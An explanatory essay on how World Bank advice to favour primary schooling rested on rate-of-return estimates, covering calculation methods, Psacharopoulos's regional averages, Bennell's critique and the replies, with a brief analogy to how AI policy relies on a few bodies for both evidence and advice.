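# How rates of return to education became World Bank doctrine, and what AI policy advice can learn from it

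## Human capital, the World Bank and the idea of a rate of return

From the 1980s the World Bank advised governments in developing countries to shift public money from universities to primary schools and to have students pay more of the cost of university.

The Bank is an international lender owned by its member governments, and its case for this advice was mainly economic. Economists had estimated how much each extra year of schooling raises a person's pay, compared that gain with the cost, and expressed the result as a yearly percentage, the rate of return. In the estimates the Bank used, primary schooling had the highest rate once public spending was included in the cost, followed by secondary schooling and then university. In *Using and Abusing Rates of Return*, a critique from Britain's Institute of Development Studies, Bennell (1995) counted at least six places where the Bank's 1995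 review of education policy repeats this order. The review also argued that cheap university places are unfair because university students come disproportionately from richer families, so the subsidy goes to the better off. This argument does not depend on the rate of return.

The advice combines two claims that are easily confused: that schooling pays, and that primary schooling pays best everywhere. Most evidence supports the first, but the evidence did not establish the second, which is the claim a finance minister needed when deciding which budget to cut.

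### Schooling as an investment

Human capital means skills and knowledge treated as an investment that costs money now and raises output and pay later. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos (2018), in *Returns to Investment in Education*, trace the idea to Adam Smith and Alfred Marshall, but date the formal models only from about 1960, when the American economist Theodore Schultz took it up. Schultz (1972), in *Human Capital*, wrote that an "unexplained rise in the economic value of man" had led to the concept. Human work had become more valuable, and economists could not say why. If people had been investing in themselves, through schooling among other things, economists could extend their existing theory of investment to people.

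Gary Becker's 1964 book, also called *Human Capital*, set out a general theory and tested it on education. According to its publisher's summary, education had paid a substantial return to the people who got it and had "probably" also done much to raise American productivity. The second claim needs the "probably" because a survey can record what graduates earn, but the effect of their schooling on everyone else's output has to be inferred.

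Suppose a nineteen-year-old leaves her job for a year to take a course. She pays $2,000 in fees and loses $8,000 in wages, so the year costs her $10,000. For the next forty years she earns $1,000 a year more than she would have without the course. Her rate of return is just under 10 percent a year. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos liken this figure to the yield on a savings account or a government bond. As with any other investment, the course is worth taking if the return is higher than the cost of borrowing the money plus a margin for risk.

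That figure is her private return, which counts only what she or her family pays and earns. Suppose the state also spent $10,000 on her year of education, for teachers' salaries and the building. The full cost is then $20,000, the gain is still $1,000 a year (leaving taxes aside), and the return on the full cost, called the social return, is about 4 percent.

In this literature, the "social" return to education usually includes the public costs of schooling but leaves out the benefits to other people. The name misleads many readers because it suggests that those benefits are included and that the social return should therefore be larger than the private one. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos say that it should ideally include benefits such as lives saved because a woman with more education keeps better sanitation, but they find the evidence too scanty to put numbers on them. The social return therefore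 typically comes out lower than the private return, and the gap mostly reflects the size of the public subsidy.

The Bank's advice on public spending follows from the social return, and its advice on fees follows from the private return. The 1995 review compared the social return with what capital could earn in other uses, which it put at 8 to 10 percent. By that test the imaginary course is a good investment for the student but a poor one for the treasury. If a student stands to gain far more than the cost of borrowing, she will probably still enrol when the state raises fees, and the state can spend the savings elsewhere.

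Primary schooling might have the highest rate of return because a primary school costs little to run and a seven-year-old gives up little or no pay to attend it. Even a modest rise in later earnings is therefore large relative to the cost. A university costs more to run, and its students give up an adult wage. But researchers often assume a figure for the pay a child gives up instead of measuring it, particularly where children work on family farms, and the standard formulas treat that pay in different ways.

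### A lender that also does research

The World Bank consists of two lending bodies. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, or IBRD, dates from 1944 and lends at roughly market rates to middle-income countries and to some poorer ones with good credit. The International Development Association, or IDA, dates from 1960 and gives cheap loans and grants to the poorest countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2026), 86 countries can borrow from the IBRD and 76 can draw on IDA, with some eligible for both. The Bank approved $90 billion of new projects in the year to June 2026.

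The IBRD gets most of its money by borrowing from investors, who lend cheaply because member governments back the debt. IDA relies more on contributions from richer members. Members that put in more money get more votes. The United States holds about 16 percent of the votes at the IBRD, enough to block the major decisions that need an 85 percent majority. Each member appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, and people in those jobs are familiar with yearly percentage returns.

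The World Bank's *International Bank for Reconstruction and Development*, an introduction to the larger of its two lenders, describes the offer to middle-income countries as a combination of finance, knowledge and technical services. Banerjee, Deaton and colleagues (2006), a panel reviewing the Bank's research, asked in *An Evaluation of World Bank Research, 1998–2005* why the lender should also provide the knowledge. A commercial bank needs analysts to tell it which loans are safe, because it loses money when a project fails. The panel argued that this reason does not apply to the World Bank, which usually loses no money on a failed project, because the borrowing government guarantees repayment out of its general revenue.

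The panel gave other reasons. Staff who advise governments face questions every day that research can help answer, and good economists give the advice credibility. Bank researchers can get data that outsiders cannot easily get from national statistical offices. They can also build an evaluation into a project before it starts, which is hard to do from a university.

Because of how the loans are repaid, a school programme that raises nobody's pay never shows up as a bad debt. If the advice behind it was wrong, researchers have to discover that, and much of the relevant research came from the institution that gave the advice.

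Banerjee and colleagues saw this danger in the Bank's work on globalization, aid and poverty. They found that the Bank gave great prominence to internal research that favoured its positions and ignored research that did not. Their finding shows that the arrangement can go wrong in this way, but it does not prove that the education advice had the same fault. Their review covered a later period than the one in which the Bank took up rates of return, and they praised some of the Bank's work on how schools and clinics operate.

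Critics disagree about the remedy. Martin Ravallion, a former head of research at the Bank, argued on a World Bank blog that rewarding staff for how much they lend makes it harder for them to give objective but unwelcome advice. Even so, in *The World Bank*, Ravallion (2016) wanted to keep lending and knowledge together, provided that knowledge drives the loans. An essay on the WBG Alumni site recommends increasingly separating the two, arguing that each harms the quality of the other. Separation would free researchers from the lending programme, but they would lose some of the access that the 2006 panel valued.

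Bennell reports that the World Bank's education lending grew eightfold in twenty years and reached almost $2.0 billion in 1994, over a quarter of all donor assistance to education in developing countries. But governments pay for most schooling themselves, so the Bank could move more money through its advice than through its loans when a ministry changed its own budget to follow the advice.

The Bank's share of the research was also growing. Bennell complained that its staff and consultants were doing a rapidly rising proportion of the policy research on education, and Zapp (2017), in *World Bank and Education*, says it has become one of the world's most important producers of such research. The Bank also remains a major funder. Its Independent Evaluation Group counts $25 billion committed to basic education between fiscal years 2012 and 2022. The World Bank's *Education and Skills*, its current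 public summary of the field, lists a portfolio of $28.6 billion in 81 countries and still states that each extra year of schooling raises hourly earnings by 9 percent.

### Why higher pay need not come from schooling

People with more schooling earn more in every country where economists have looked, but this does not show that schooling raised their pay. A clerk who finished secondary school earns more than a farmhand who left after primary, but she may have been the quicker pupil, or her father may have known the employer. Either advantage could have raised her pay even if she had left school when the farmhand did. An estimate that leaves out such differences attributes their effect on pay to schooling. Employers might also treat a certificate as a sign of ability the clerk already had, which economists call screening. Her private return would then be real, but the country would have spent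 money mainly on sorting its workers. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos think screening plays a small part, because the pay gap between more and less educated workers widens over their careers, even after employers have had time to see how able they are.

Economists use the term causal identification for showing that one thing produces another rather than merely occurring with it. The surest method would be to give different people different amounts of schooling at random. Psacharopoulos, the economist who did most to compile the world's estimates of returns to education, agreed. In *Returns to investment in education*, a Bank working paper of 1993, he called the link between education and earnings "undisputable and universal" but added that it "can be interpreted in many ways", and that only randomized data could settle the question of cause. Because it would be unethical to assign schooling by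 lottery for a study, he wrote, researchers have to rely on indirect inference and natural experiments, meaning accidents of law or circumstance that approximate random assignment.

The problem affects the ranking of school levels as well as the average return. Bennell argued that natural ability explains more of the difference in pay among people with basic education than among people who went further. If he is right, failing to adjust for ability overstates the return to primary schooling more than the return to higher levels. The ranking could then be wrong even if schooling raises pay at every level.

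### Consensus and doctrine

The same 1993 paper stated plainly that the causal question was open, yet concluded that primary education remained the "number one investment priority in developing countries". A researcher can reasonably hold both views, since governments have to spend their budgets before the evidence is complete, but it matters how much of the doubt is reported with the recommendation.

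Here, a consensus is a finding that most specialists on a question accept and remain free to test, while a doctrine is a finding that an institution expects its staff to apply. A loan officer can apply a doctrine without having read the studies or even believing them. A doctrine lasts until the institution changes its instructions, even when new evidence might be enough to end a consensus.

The Bank formally separates research from policy. Its working papers, including the 2018 review by Psacharopoulos and Patrinos, carry a notice that the findings are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent the Bank's views. The 1995 review, however, disclaimed being a policy paper but plainly addressed policy makers and the Bank's own officials, as Watson observed in *Banking on Key Reforms for Educational Development*. Bennell found one mention of rates of return in the Bank's 1980 education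 policy paper and more than thirty in the 114 pages of the 1995 review. Counting mentions is a crude measure, and the review did qualify its advice. Basic education "ought usually" to come first, and governments were to fit their policies to their own circumstances. But such qualifications are easily lost when an official turns a review into the terms of a loan.

In *What 50 years of “Returns to Education” has given us* (2015), Harry Patrinos, a manager at the Bank, described the influence of the estimates there. He credited Psacharopoulos with influencing how the Bank lent for primary schooling. Psacharopoulos had worked at the Bank from 1981 to 1998, overseeing education research and policy work. Patrinos also reported his own newer estimates, in which higher education had the highest returns. Those appear to be private returns, so they do not directly contradict a claim about social ones.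 But they show that the ranking of education levels depends on whether the returns are private or social, and perhaps on the decade.

AI policy is comparable to this history because governments again rely on a few bodies for both evidence and advice on what to do about it. AI companies, government institutes and a handful of research groups measure what AI models can do, and many of them also recommend what the law should require. Like education ministries in 1995, officials who receive a score or a risk estimate often have little means of redoing the calculation. The comparison is imperfect because groups that test AI models, unlike the World Bank, have no loans to withhold from governments that ignore their advice.

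## How a rate of return to schooling is calculated

To calculate a rate of return, economists have to make assumptions about the extra pay that schooling brings and the cost of the schooling, and some of those assumptions can change which level of schooling has the highest return. Psacharopoulos (1981) described three methods in *Returns to Education*: a full calculation over a working life, a shortcut that uses average pay, and a statistical regression.

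### The full method

In the full method, the rate of return is the discount rate at which the value of the extra earnings equals the cost of the schooling. Discounting means reducing the value of money that arrives later, because money received today could earn interest. At 10 percent a year, $1,000 that arrives in one year is worth $909 today, and $1,000 in forty years is worth $22.

The nineteen-year-old in the earlier example gave up $10,000 for a year's course and gained $1,000 a year for forty years. At a discount rate of 8 percent, her gains are worth about $11,900, more than the course cost. At 10 percent, they are worth about $9,800, slightly less than it cost. The gains equal the cost at about 9.8 percent, which is her rate of return. No simple formula gives this rate, so a computer finds it by trying one rate after another.

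Psacharopoulos used the example of a student at university from age 18 to 22. The private cost is what a secondary school leaver would have earned in those four years. The gain is how much more graduates earn than secondary school leavers at each age from 22 to 65. To calculate the social return, economists add the public cost of a university place and use pay before tax instead of after tax, though Psacharopoulos says the tax makes little difference.

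Economists had been comparing lifetime earnings with the cost of education since at least 1935 (Chiswick, *Estimating Returns to Schooling and Experience*, 2023). The early studies used net present value, the discounted gains minus the costs, which is a sum of money rather than a percentage. Psacharopoulos thought this measure had become less common mainly because people found it harder to interpret.

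The full method requires figures for pay at every age and level of schooling, which few developing countries had. When a survey covers only a handful of people in each group, average pay varies erratically from one age to the next. Errors in the first years after graduation distort the rate of return most, because discounting reduces earnings in those years least. Researchers therefore often fitted a smooth curve to the pay figures before calculating the rate of return.

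Because even a large survey covers only one moment, researchers usually estimate what a twenty-year-old school leaver will earn at fifty from what fifty-year-olds with the same schooling earn now. In *Rates of Return to Education*, a review of the African studies, Bennell objected that the number of school leavers had grown much faster than the number of wage jobs. In Ghana, enrolment rose by about 1.3 million between the late 1960s and about 1990, while wage jobs rose by 80,000. He cited research on Kenyan factory workers in which primary schooling returned 17 percent across all workers. Among the less experienced, primary schooling returned only 12 percent and secondary schooling 13 percent. A government deciding whether to build more schools needs the figure for recent school leavers.

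### The short-cut method

Where a survey gives only average pay at each level of schooling, economists can divide the yearly gain by the total cost:

rate of return = yearly pay gain ÷ (years of schooling × cost per year)

The cost of each year of schooling is the pay the student gives up. For a social return, the cost also includes public spending per student.

Suppose people who finished only primary school earn 1,000 a year and people who finished secondary school earn 1,600. Secondary school lasts five years, so a student gives up 5,000 in pay to gain 600 a year. The private return is 600 divided by 5,000, or 12 percent. The state also spends 300 a year on each student, so the total cost is 6,500 and the social return is 9.2 percent.

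People in this country who never went to school earn 700 a year. Six years of primary school raises pay to 1,000, a gain of 300 a year. The state spends 50 a year on each pupil, or 300 over the six years. With the same schools and adult wages, the social return still depends on the value of the work a child would otherwise have done. If that work is worth nothing, the total cost is 300 and the return is 100 percent. If it is worth 200 a year, the cost is 1,500 and the return is 20 percent. If it is worth 400 a year, the cost is 2,700 and the return is 11 percent.

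Unlike the full method, the short-cut leaves out the interest that builds up on the costs while the student is still at school. The table below shows the results of both methods for the imaginary country, assuming that the pay gaps begin as soon as school ends and last indefinitely.

| Level and type of return | Value of child's work per year | Short-cut method | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary, private | – | 12% | 9.9% |
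| Secondary, social | – | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Primary, social | 0 | 100% | 38% |
| Primary, social | 200 | 20% | 14% |
| Primary, social | 400 | 11% | 8.9% |

The short-cut method overstates high returns the most. This favours primary schooling when researchers assign no value to children's work, because that assumption raises the estimated return. A twelve-year-old leaving primary school would also wait some years to earn an adult wage, and accounting for that delay would lower the primary figures further.

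The same can happen with real data. Bennell applied the short-cut to the figures from an Ethiopian study and got returns that were 2.7 times the full-method result for primary schooling, about twice the result for secondary, and only a third of the result for university. One likely reason for the low university figure is that the short-cut uses the average pay of secondary leavers of all ages, which is more than an eighteen-year-old gives up by going to university. Psacharopoulos suggested using the pay of people aged roughly 35 to 45 to reduce such distortions.

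Despite these faults, the short-cut is coming back into use. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2023) recommend it in *Estimating returns to education* for countries without detailed data, partly because public costs are easy to include in the calculation.

### What a child's work is worth

Bennell recalculated the social return to primary schooling in seven African countries under different assumptions about the income a pupil gives up. He expressed that income as a share of what a person with no schooling earns.

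| Country | No income given up | 10% of an unschooled wage | One third of an unschooled wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 200.0% | 54.3% | 20.1% |
| Liberia | 162.7% | 121.2% | 76.0% |
| Uganda | 117.0% | 31.0% | 11.4% |
| Ethiopia | 106.7% | 81.0% | 51.2% |
| Botswana | 56.7% | 44.8% | 30.1% |
| Somalia | 25.5% | 18.1% | 11.4% |
| Malawi | 14.7% | – | 11.1% |
| Average | 97.6% | 58.4% (six countries) | 30.2% |

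The average return falls from 97.6 percent to 30.2 percent, and Uganda's from 117 percent to 11.4 percent. The drop is steepest where schools cost little compared with wages, because the child's lost work then makes up most of the total cost. Burkina Faso's return falls by nine tenths and Liberia's by about half.

Bennell used the short-cut for this table, so the high figures are too high and the fall is steeper than the full method would give. Even so, 30 percent is well above the 8 to 10 percent that the Bank expected from other uses of capital. The table is therefore weak evidence against spending on primary schools, but much stronger evidence against trusting a ranking of school levels when nobody has measured what the children would have produced if they had not been in school.

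Few researchers had measured what primary pupils give up by attending school. Nearly half of the African studies for which Bennell had cost data put this loss at zero. Psacharopoulos assumed a loss of one third of an unschooled worker's wage in his own study of Burkina Faso, but he held that primary pupils in most countries have no earnings to give up. Bennell replied that children in farming families do unpaid work that the household depends on. He wanted detailed surveys of how families divide their work, though he allowed that these might show that some households gain because school frees an adult or an older child from looking after the pupil.

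For secondary students, the usual assumption tends to understate the return. Researchers assumed that students gave up the average wage of working people their age. But Bennell argued that where many young people are looking for work, an employer who loses a student to school can hire someone else, so the economy loses little output. In the imaginary country, if a secondary student's absence costs the economy 500 a year instead of 1,000, the short-cut social return rises from 9.2 to 15 percent. That is higher than the return to primary schooling if a child's work is worth 400.

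### The Mincer regression

The third method takes its name from the American economist Jacob Mincer, whose 1974 book popularized it. Researchers collect the pay, schooling and work experience of many individuals and find the values of a, r, b and c that best fit this equation:

ln w = a + rS + bX + cX²

Here w is pay, ln is the natural logarithm, S is years of schooling and X is years of work experience. The number r is the Mincer coefficient. If r is 0.10, each extra year of schooling goes with roughly 10 percent more pay among people with the same experience.

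To see why this is called a rate of return, suppose that schooling costs nothing except lost pay and that the gain in pay lasts indefinitely. Someone who could earn w gives it up for a year to study. For a return of r, she has to earn rw more in every later year, so her new pay must be w(1 + r). If she studies for a second year, she gives up this higher amount, and her pay afterwards must be w(1 + r)². After S years of study, it must be w(1 + r)^S.

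Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of her pay is ln w + S × ln(1 + r). When r is small, ln(1 + r) is close to r, so each year of schooling adds about r to the logarithm of pay. The two experience terms are included because pay usually rises quickly early in a career and more slowly later. Mincer explained that pattern by supposing that workers spend less of their time on training as they get older.

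Heckman, Lochner and Todd (2005), in *Earnings Functions, Rates of Return and Treatment Effects*, examined when the coefficient is a true rate of return. They listed these conditions:

- Each extra year of schooling raises pay by the same percentage.
- The percentage gap in pay between people with more and less schooling is the same at every level of experience.
- Students pay no fees and bear no other costs, including the unpleasantness of studying.
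- There are no taxes to take into account.
- People work for the same number of years however long they stayed at school.

Their calculation also assumes that students know what they will earn. If these conditions don't hold, the coefficient still describes how pay differs with schooling, but it may not be the return on the investment.

Heckman and his co-authors tested the first two conditions on American census data for white and black men from 1940 to 1990. They rejected the first in every census, and the second in every census after 1950 for white men and in 1980 and 1990 for black men. A single Mincer coefficient, which for white men lay between 10 and 13 percent over the whole period, hides large differences in the return to different years of schooling. Among white men in 1970, finishing high school had a return of 30 percent, while staying for ten years instead of eight had a return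 of only 3 percent. The length of working life hardly mattered, because discounting leaves little value in the last few years of a career.

A more flexible calculation did not solve the problem. It gave a return of 50 percent for white men finishing high school in 1990, which Heckman and colleagues considered implausible. They suspected the figure was high partly because men who dropped out in later decades were less able than earlier dropouts. A ministry in Malawi also cannot use the American results to work out how far off its own Mincer coefficient is.

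The basic Mincer equation gives one private return for all schooling, so it cannot rank primary against secondary education. To rank levels, researchers estimate the pay difference for each level and divide it by the years the level takes. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos complained in 2002 that many researchers leave out the division and report the whole pay difference as a return.

In the imaginary country, this version gives a private return of 5.9 percent for primary schooling and 9.4 percent for secondary. The order has reversed because the regression assumes that a six-year-old gives up the full adult wage of 700. Psacharopoulos considered this a serious defect because it makes the Mincer method understate the return to primary schooling. He was right that a small child does not give up an adult's wage, but the correction depends entirely on the value assigned to the child's work.

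Public costs are also hard to fit into the regression. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos warned in 2018 that Mincer returns are private only and that readers should not compare them directly with returns from the full method. But the Mincer equation is so common that many people who use it no longer cite Mincer, according to *Estimating the return to schooling using the Mincer equation*.

Heckman and his co-authors raised another problem, which affects any return calculated one level at a time. Part of the value of finishing high school is the option of going to college. The same is true of primary school, since a child who has not finished it can rarely go on to secondary. A country could therefore have a low return to primary schooling by itself and still need more of it to fill its secondary schools.

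### Whose pay, and whose benefits

All three methods need pay data, and most of the African studies took theirs from formal wage jobs. Such jobs employed under 4 percent of the labour force in Burkina Faso and about 14 percent in Kenya. Primary school leavers mostly worked on farms or in small informal businesses, where incomes were usually lower. When a 1969 Kenyan study allowed for farm incomes, its estimate of the social return to primary schooling fell from 14 percent to 5 percent.

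Psacharopoulos knew of the problem. In his study of Burkina Faso, he wrote that nobody could recommend expanding the school system on evidence from "a mere 1.5% select group of the labour force", meaning people in private wage jobs. His 1981 survey put more weight on studies in which farmers with more schooling grew more rice. Lower incomes do not always mean lower returns, because if an unschooled farmer earns little, a child gives up little by going to school instead of farming. Bennell accepted that the return among the self-employed could even be higher.

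Unemployment lowers the return when it delays the first job. Suppose a secondary leaver in the imaginary country looks for work for a year while someone who left after primary school is earning. The private return is then the same as if secondary school had lasted six years. Under the full method it falls from 9.9 to 8.1 percent, but after a search of only three months it would still be 9.4 percent. Psacharopoulos argued that most unemployed school leavers find work within a few months, so a whole lifetime's earnings should not be cut by the youth unemployment rate. Bennell thought that leaving unemployment out was a serious omission where youth unemployment was high. The disagreement is about how long school leavers wait for work, which an unemployment rate alone does not measure.

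Many of the wage earners in these studies worked for the state. A civil servant's salary is a reasonable guide to what a student can expect to earn, so it can be used to calculate a private return. But governments set salaries partly for political reasons, which makes them a poor measure of what the student will produce. The Senegalese estimates used only public salaries. Psacharopoulos cited evidence from Brazil and Malaysia that using public pay understates the true return. Bennell answered that in much of Africa the private employers of skilled workers were few and often faced little competition, so their wages were not a reliable measure of output either. He thought it almost impossible to say in advance whether the estimates would be too high or too low.

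Leaving benefits to other people out of the social return weakens the Bank's case for public spending. Economists often justify such spending by showing that an activity benefits society more than it benefits the person who pays for it. A figure that includes the public costs but not the wider benefits can hardly ever show this. Boissiere (2004), in *Rationale for Public Investments in Primary Education in Developing Countries*, a background paper for the Bank's evaluation department, noted that private returns to primary schooling exceeded social returns by roughly 40 percent. Taken at face value, he wrote, such figures would make a weak case for public support. He thought the social estimates might be too low because they missed the benefits to others. He also gave a separate reason for public spending, that poor families often cannot borrow to pay for school even when the private return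 is high.

Attempts to measure the missing benefits have produced very different results. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos described a Ugandan study in which an extra year of primary schooling was associated with a 2.8 percent rise in a farmer's output if the farmer had the schooling, and a 4.3 percent rise if neighbouring farmers had it. In a similar Ethiopian study, the figures were 2 percent and 56 percent, but Psacharopoulos and Patrinos thought 56 percent was too high to believe.

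Universities can have wider benefits as well. At the time of Bennell's African studies, governments and companies in the region employed many foreign professionals at high salaries, and a local graduate who replaced one saved the country money. None of the studies counted this saving. Bennell calculated that including it would raise the social return to university in Burkina Faso from 21.3 to 71.4 percent, compared with 20.1 percent for primary schooling. A gain that large would last only until local graduates had replaced the foreigners.

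## How country studies were combined into a world pattern

A country's estimated rate of return to education depends on choices such as how to value a child's work. Psacharopoulos gathered studies that differed in these choices and averaged their results by region and level of schooling. His first compilation, the 1973 book *Returns to Education*, covered 53 studies from 32 countries. He concluded that returns to schooling were higher in poor countries than in rich ones, and that in poor countries they were also higher than returns to physical capital such as infrastructure. The World Bank blog post *50 years after landmark study, returns to education remain strong* credits the book with revolutionizing the field.

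### From separate studies to regional averages

Most of the research in the book dated from the 1960s. While preparing the Bank's *World Development Report* for 1980, economists worried that the pattern might have changed since then and asked Psacharopoulos for an update. The update covered 44 countries and appeared in *Education and Income* (1980), by Jamison, Berry and colleagues.

Psacharopoulos preferred estimates that used the full method, compared each level of schooling with the one below it, and made no adjustment for ability or unemployment. If a country had several studies, he chose the one he thought most comparable with the rest. If it had only an old one, he kept it. He accepted studies that gave few details of their survey, as long as an author, a journal referee or a thesis committee had considered the work fit to publish.

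He then took a simple average of each region's available estimates at each level, so a single study could change the result a lot. In 1980 the average social return to primary schooling in Latin America was 44 percent, based on only three countries. Chile's estimate was 24 percent, Mexico's was 25, and Venezuela's, from a 1957 survey, was 82. Without Venezuela the average would have been under 25 percent. By the 1994 compilation the Latin American average had fallen to 17.9 percent. Bennell says that Psacharopoulos and a colleague had by then made new estimates for almost the whole region. The fall was probably due more to these new studies than to any change in the actual return to schooling.

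The 1994 compilation, which Psacharopoulos had circulated as a Bank working paper the year before, became the standard reference. Bennell (1995), in *Rates of Return to Education in Asia*, reproduced its regional averages from the working paper:

| Region | Primary: social | Primary: private | Secondary: social | Secondary: private | Higher: social | Higher: private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
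| Sub-Saharan Africa | 24.3% | 41.3% | 18.2% | 26.6% | 11.2% | 27.8% |
| Asia | 19.9% | 39.0% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 11.7% | 19.9% |
| Europe, Middle East and North Africa | 15.5% | 17.4% | 11.2% | 15.9% | 10.6% | 21.7% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 17.9% | 26.2% | 12.8% | 16.8% | 12.3% | 19.7% |
| OECD (mostly rich countries) | – | – | 10.2% | 12.4% | 8.7% | 12.3% |

Rich countries have no figure for primary schooling because too few of their workers had missed it to provide a comparison. Everywhere else, the social return is highest for primary schooling, then secondary, then higher education. Psacharopoulos presented this primary-first pattern as confirmation of his earlier reviews. Private returns only partly follow this pattern, since higher education has a larger private return than secondary school in all four developing regions.

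Psacharopoulos drew three other patterns from his compilations. Returns were higher in poorer countries. They exceeded the roughly 10 percent that capital could earn elsewhere. Private returns also exceeded social ones, and higher education received the largest public subsidy.

The averages supported some of these claims better than the individual countries did. In 1980 Psacharopoulos wrote that "all rates of return" were well above 10 percent, but the table by Jamison and colleagues listed social returns of 7.0, 6.5 and 8.5 percent for the Philippines. Support for the claim about subsidies depends on how the gap between private and social returns is measured. In the 1994 averages for Africa, Asia and Latin America, the gap in percentage points was widest for primary schooling. As a proportion of the social return, it was widest for higher education everywhere except Asia.

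### Bennell's country-by-country check

Bennell looked at the individual countries behind the averages. Of the 34 developing countries with estimates of social returns for all three levels of education, primary schooling had the highest return by more than two percentage points in 17. In the other 17, either another level had a higher return or primary schooling led by two points or less. In sub-Saharan Africa, primary schooling had a clear lead in only 4 of 13 countries.

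Primary schooling came first in half the countries. If each level were equally likely to come first, it would have done so in about a third, so the figures do suggest a tendency. But a finance minister without a national study could not tell whether primary schooling came first in their own country.

Bennell also found that in 29 of 45 countries at least one level of education had a social return of 10 percent or less. This counts against the claim that every level of education has a higher return than other investments. It does not directly test the ranking of the levels, because the low return could be at any of the three.

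In Asia, the size of primary education's lead over secondary depended on the type of average. In the seven countries with estimates of social returns for all three levels, the mean return was 18.9 percent for primary, 13.4 percent for secondary and 11.5 percent for higher education. The medians were 13.3, 13.0 and 10.8 percent. Bennell noticed that primary's lead over secondary almost disappears when medians are used, because three high estimates, for India, Taiwan and Thailand, had pulled up the mean.

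The Thai estimate was also wrong. The compilation gave a primary return of 30.5 percent, but Bennell's corrected figure was 17 percent. Mark Blaug, the British economist who did the original study, had doubts even about his own result, because his earnings data came only from Greater Bangkok. He thought it "extremely doubtful" that farmers with primary schooling earned as much as workers there.

The African data were worse. Bennell tracked down 17 of the 18 studies and judged that eight of them relied largely on guesses about what people with different amounts of schooling earned. Psacharopoulos had taken his own figures for Burkina Faso from interviews with an unstated number of employers during a Bank mission. The estimated return to primary schooling in Uganda was 66 percent, but the researchers had almost no data on workers with little schooling. A few years later, a proper survey in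 neighbouring Kenya found a return of about 20 percent before adjustments.

Psacharopoulos had labelled his main table as full-method estimates, but six of the 17 African studies used the short-cut method. Botswana, with 1.5 million people, counted as much as Nigeria, with about 90 million. The Nigerian study covered only the country's Western Region. The original study of Botswana put the private return to primary schooling at 528 percent, but the compilation listed it as 99 percent.

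Most of the researchers had warned that their African estimates were imprecise, using phrases such as "rough estimates", "orders of magnitude" and "first approximations". Only four of the African studies recommended without reservation that primary schooling come first. These warnings were lost when Psacharopoulos turned the studies into a regional average.

Treating secondary education as a single category also hid differences between its lower and upper stages. In Zambia, the social return was 8.3 percent for primary schooling, 37.6 percent for lower secondary and 47.3 percent for upper secondary. When Bennell separated the two stages and corrected misreported figures, upper secondary schooling had the highest average return in Africa. He did not propose this as a new rule, because it relied on the same poor data.

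### What adjustment did to the ranking

Psacharopoulos used unadjusted estimates where he could, to keep the studies comparable. Adjusted estimates allow for other influences on pay or costs, such as ability, family background, unemployment and pupils dropping out, but each study adjusted for a different selection of these. Bennell had both kinds of estimate for primary schooling in six countries. The table shows the social returns before and after adjustment.

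| Country | Primary | Lower secondary | Upper secondary | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 20.3% → 14.7% | 28.6% → 24.6% | 18.7% → 14.5% | 9.7% → 8.9% |
| Kenya | 21.7% → 5.0% | 23.6% → 15.0% | 14.7% → 15.0% | 8.8% → 9.0% |
| India | 29.3% → 7.0% | 19.8% → 6.3% | 13.8% → 1.6% | 12.2% → 6.3% |
| Pakistan | 14.0% → 10.0% | 10.0% → 8.0% (all secondary) | – | 9.0% → 7.0% |
| Philippines | 7.0% → 5.0% | 6.5% → 6.0% (all secondary) | – | 8.5% → 7.5% |
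| Thailand | 87.5% → 34.3% | 45.1% → 14.9% (all secondary) | – | 22.0% → 9.3% |

Adjustment lowered the returns a great deal, but the level of schooling with the highest return stayed the same in all six countries. It was primary schooling in India, Pakistan and Thailand, but not in the other three. In India, primary schooling's lead shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 0.7, which is too little to base a budget on. In Kenya, primary schooling fell from second place to last.

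The Kenyan return fell by 16.7 points in all, and more than half of that came from the allowance for farm incomes. This allowance corrects for whose pay the survey covered, not for any tendency of able children to stay at school longer.

Bennell made mistakes too. He wrote that adjustment cut the primary return by at least a third in five of these six countries. His table shows a cut that large only in Kenya, India and Thailand. In the other three it was a little over a quarter. His two papers also give different adjusted figures for Thai secondary schooling, 14.9 and 18.5 percent. Neither mistake affects his count of 17 countries out of 34, which uses Psacharopoulos's own numbers.

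He also objected to the age of the data. Of the studies in the 1994 compilation, 62 percent used data more than ten years old and 24 percent more than twenty years old. In much of Africa, real wages had since fallen to between a third and a half of their level at independence.

### The replies

The Bank's 1995 education review used the regional averages, so Bennell's criticism of them also applied to the review. Its defenders included people who had produced it, among them Nicholas Burnett, who had led the team. Burnett and Patrinos, both economists in the Bank's Human Development Department, published a summary of the review's case.

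Psacharopoulos answered the African critique in a single journal page, *A reply to Bennell* (1996). He defended rates of return more generally in *Designing Educational-Policy* (1996), using the example of an official deciding how to divide new money for education. He argued that rates of return could inform that decision until researchers found something better, and that they could even lead to the opposite policy from the one planners would reach with more conventional tools.

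This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants to abandon rates of return altogether, because the official has to choose somehow, but it does not justify using a regional average in place of a national estimate. The two sides nearly agreed on that point. In 2018 Psacharopoulos and Patrinos wrote that countries without their own figures would find the averages "very tempting", but that there was no substitute for a country-specific study.

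Psacharopoulos and Patrinos had already conceded part of the case in 2002. They wrote that critics such as Bennell had attacked the compilations, "although not for the right reasons". In their view, the real reason for scepticism was that the original estimates were rarely fully comparable, because the studies differed in whom they sampled and how they calculated the return, both of which Bennell had complained about at length.

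The dispute over adjustment was more substantial. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos objected to researchers who control for occupation. If schooling helps a farmer's daughter become a clerk, comparing her only with other clerks leaves out much of the benefit of her schooling. The same objection applies to some adjustments Bennell favoured, such as the one for economic sector. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos also cited research in which ability and related factors accounted for no more than a tenth of the estimated return, though they acknowledged that developing countries needed more evidence of this kind. In *The relevance of standard estimates of rates of return to schooling*, Glewwe (1996) found from Ghanaian data that ignoring ability and school quality might well bias the estimates there.

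Even an accurate average might not help an official decide how to spend new money, because it measures what schooling earned for past pupils rather than what another school or teacher would add. Bennell gave the example of a university that cuts its costs per student and improves its library. That project could have a higher social return than another primary school, even if the average return to university is low. The same argument can also favour primary schools. Glewwe had earlier found very poor returns to primary schooling in Ghana, but he thought that small investments in the quality of those schools might bring very high returns.

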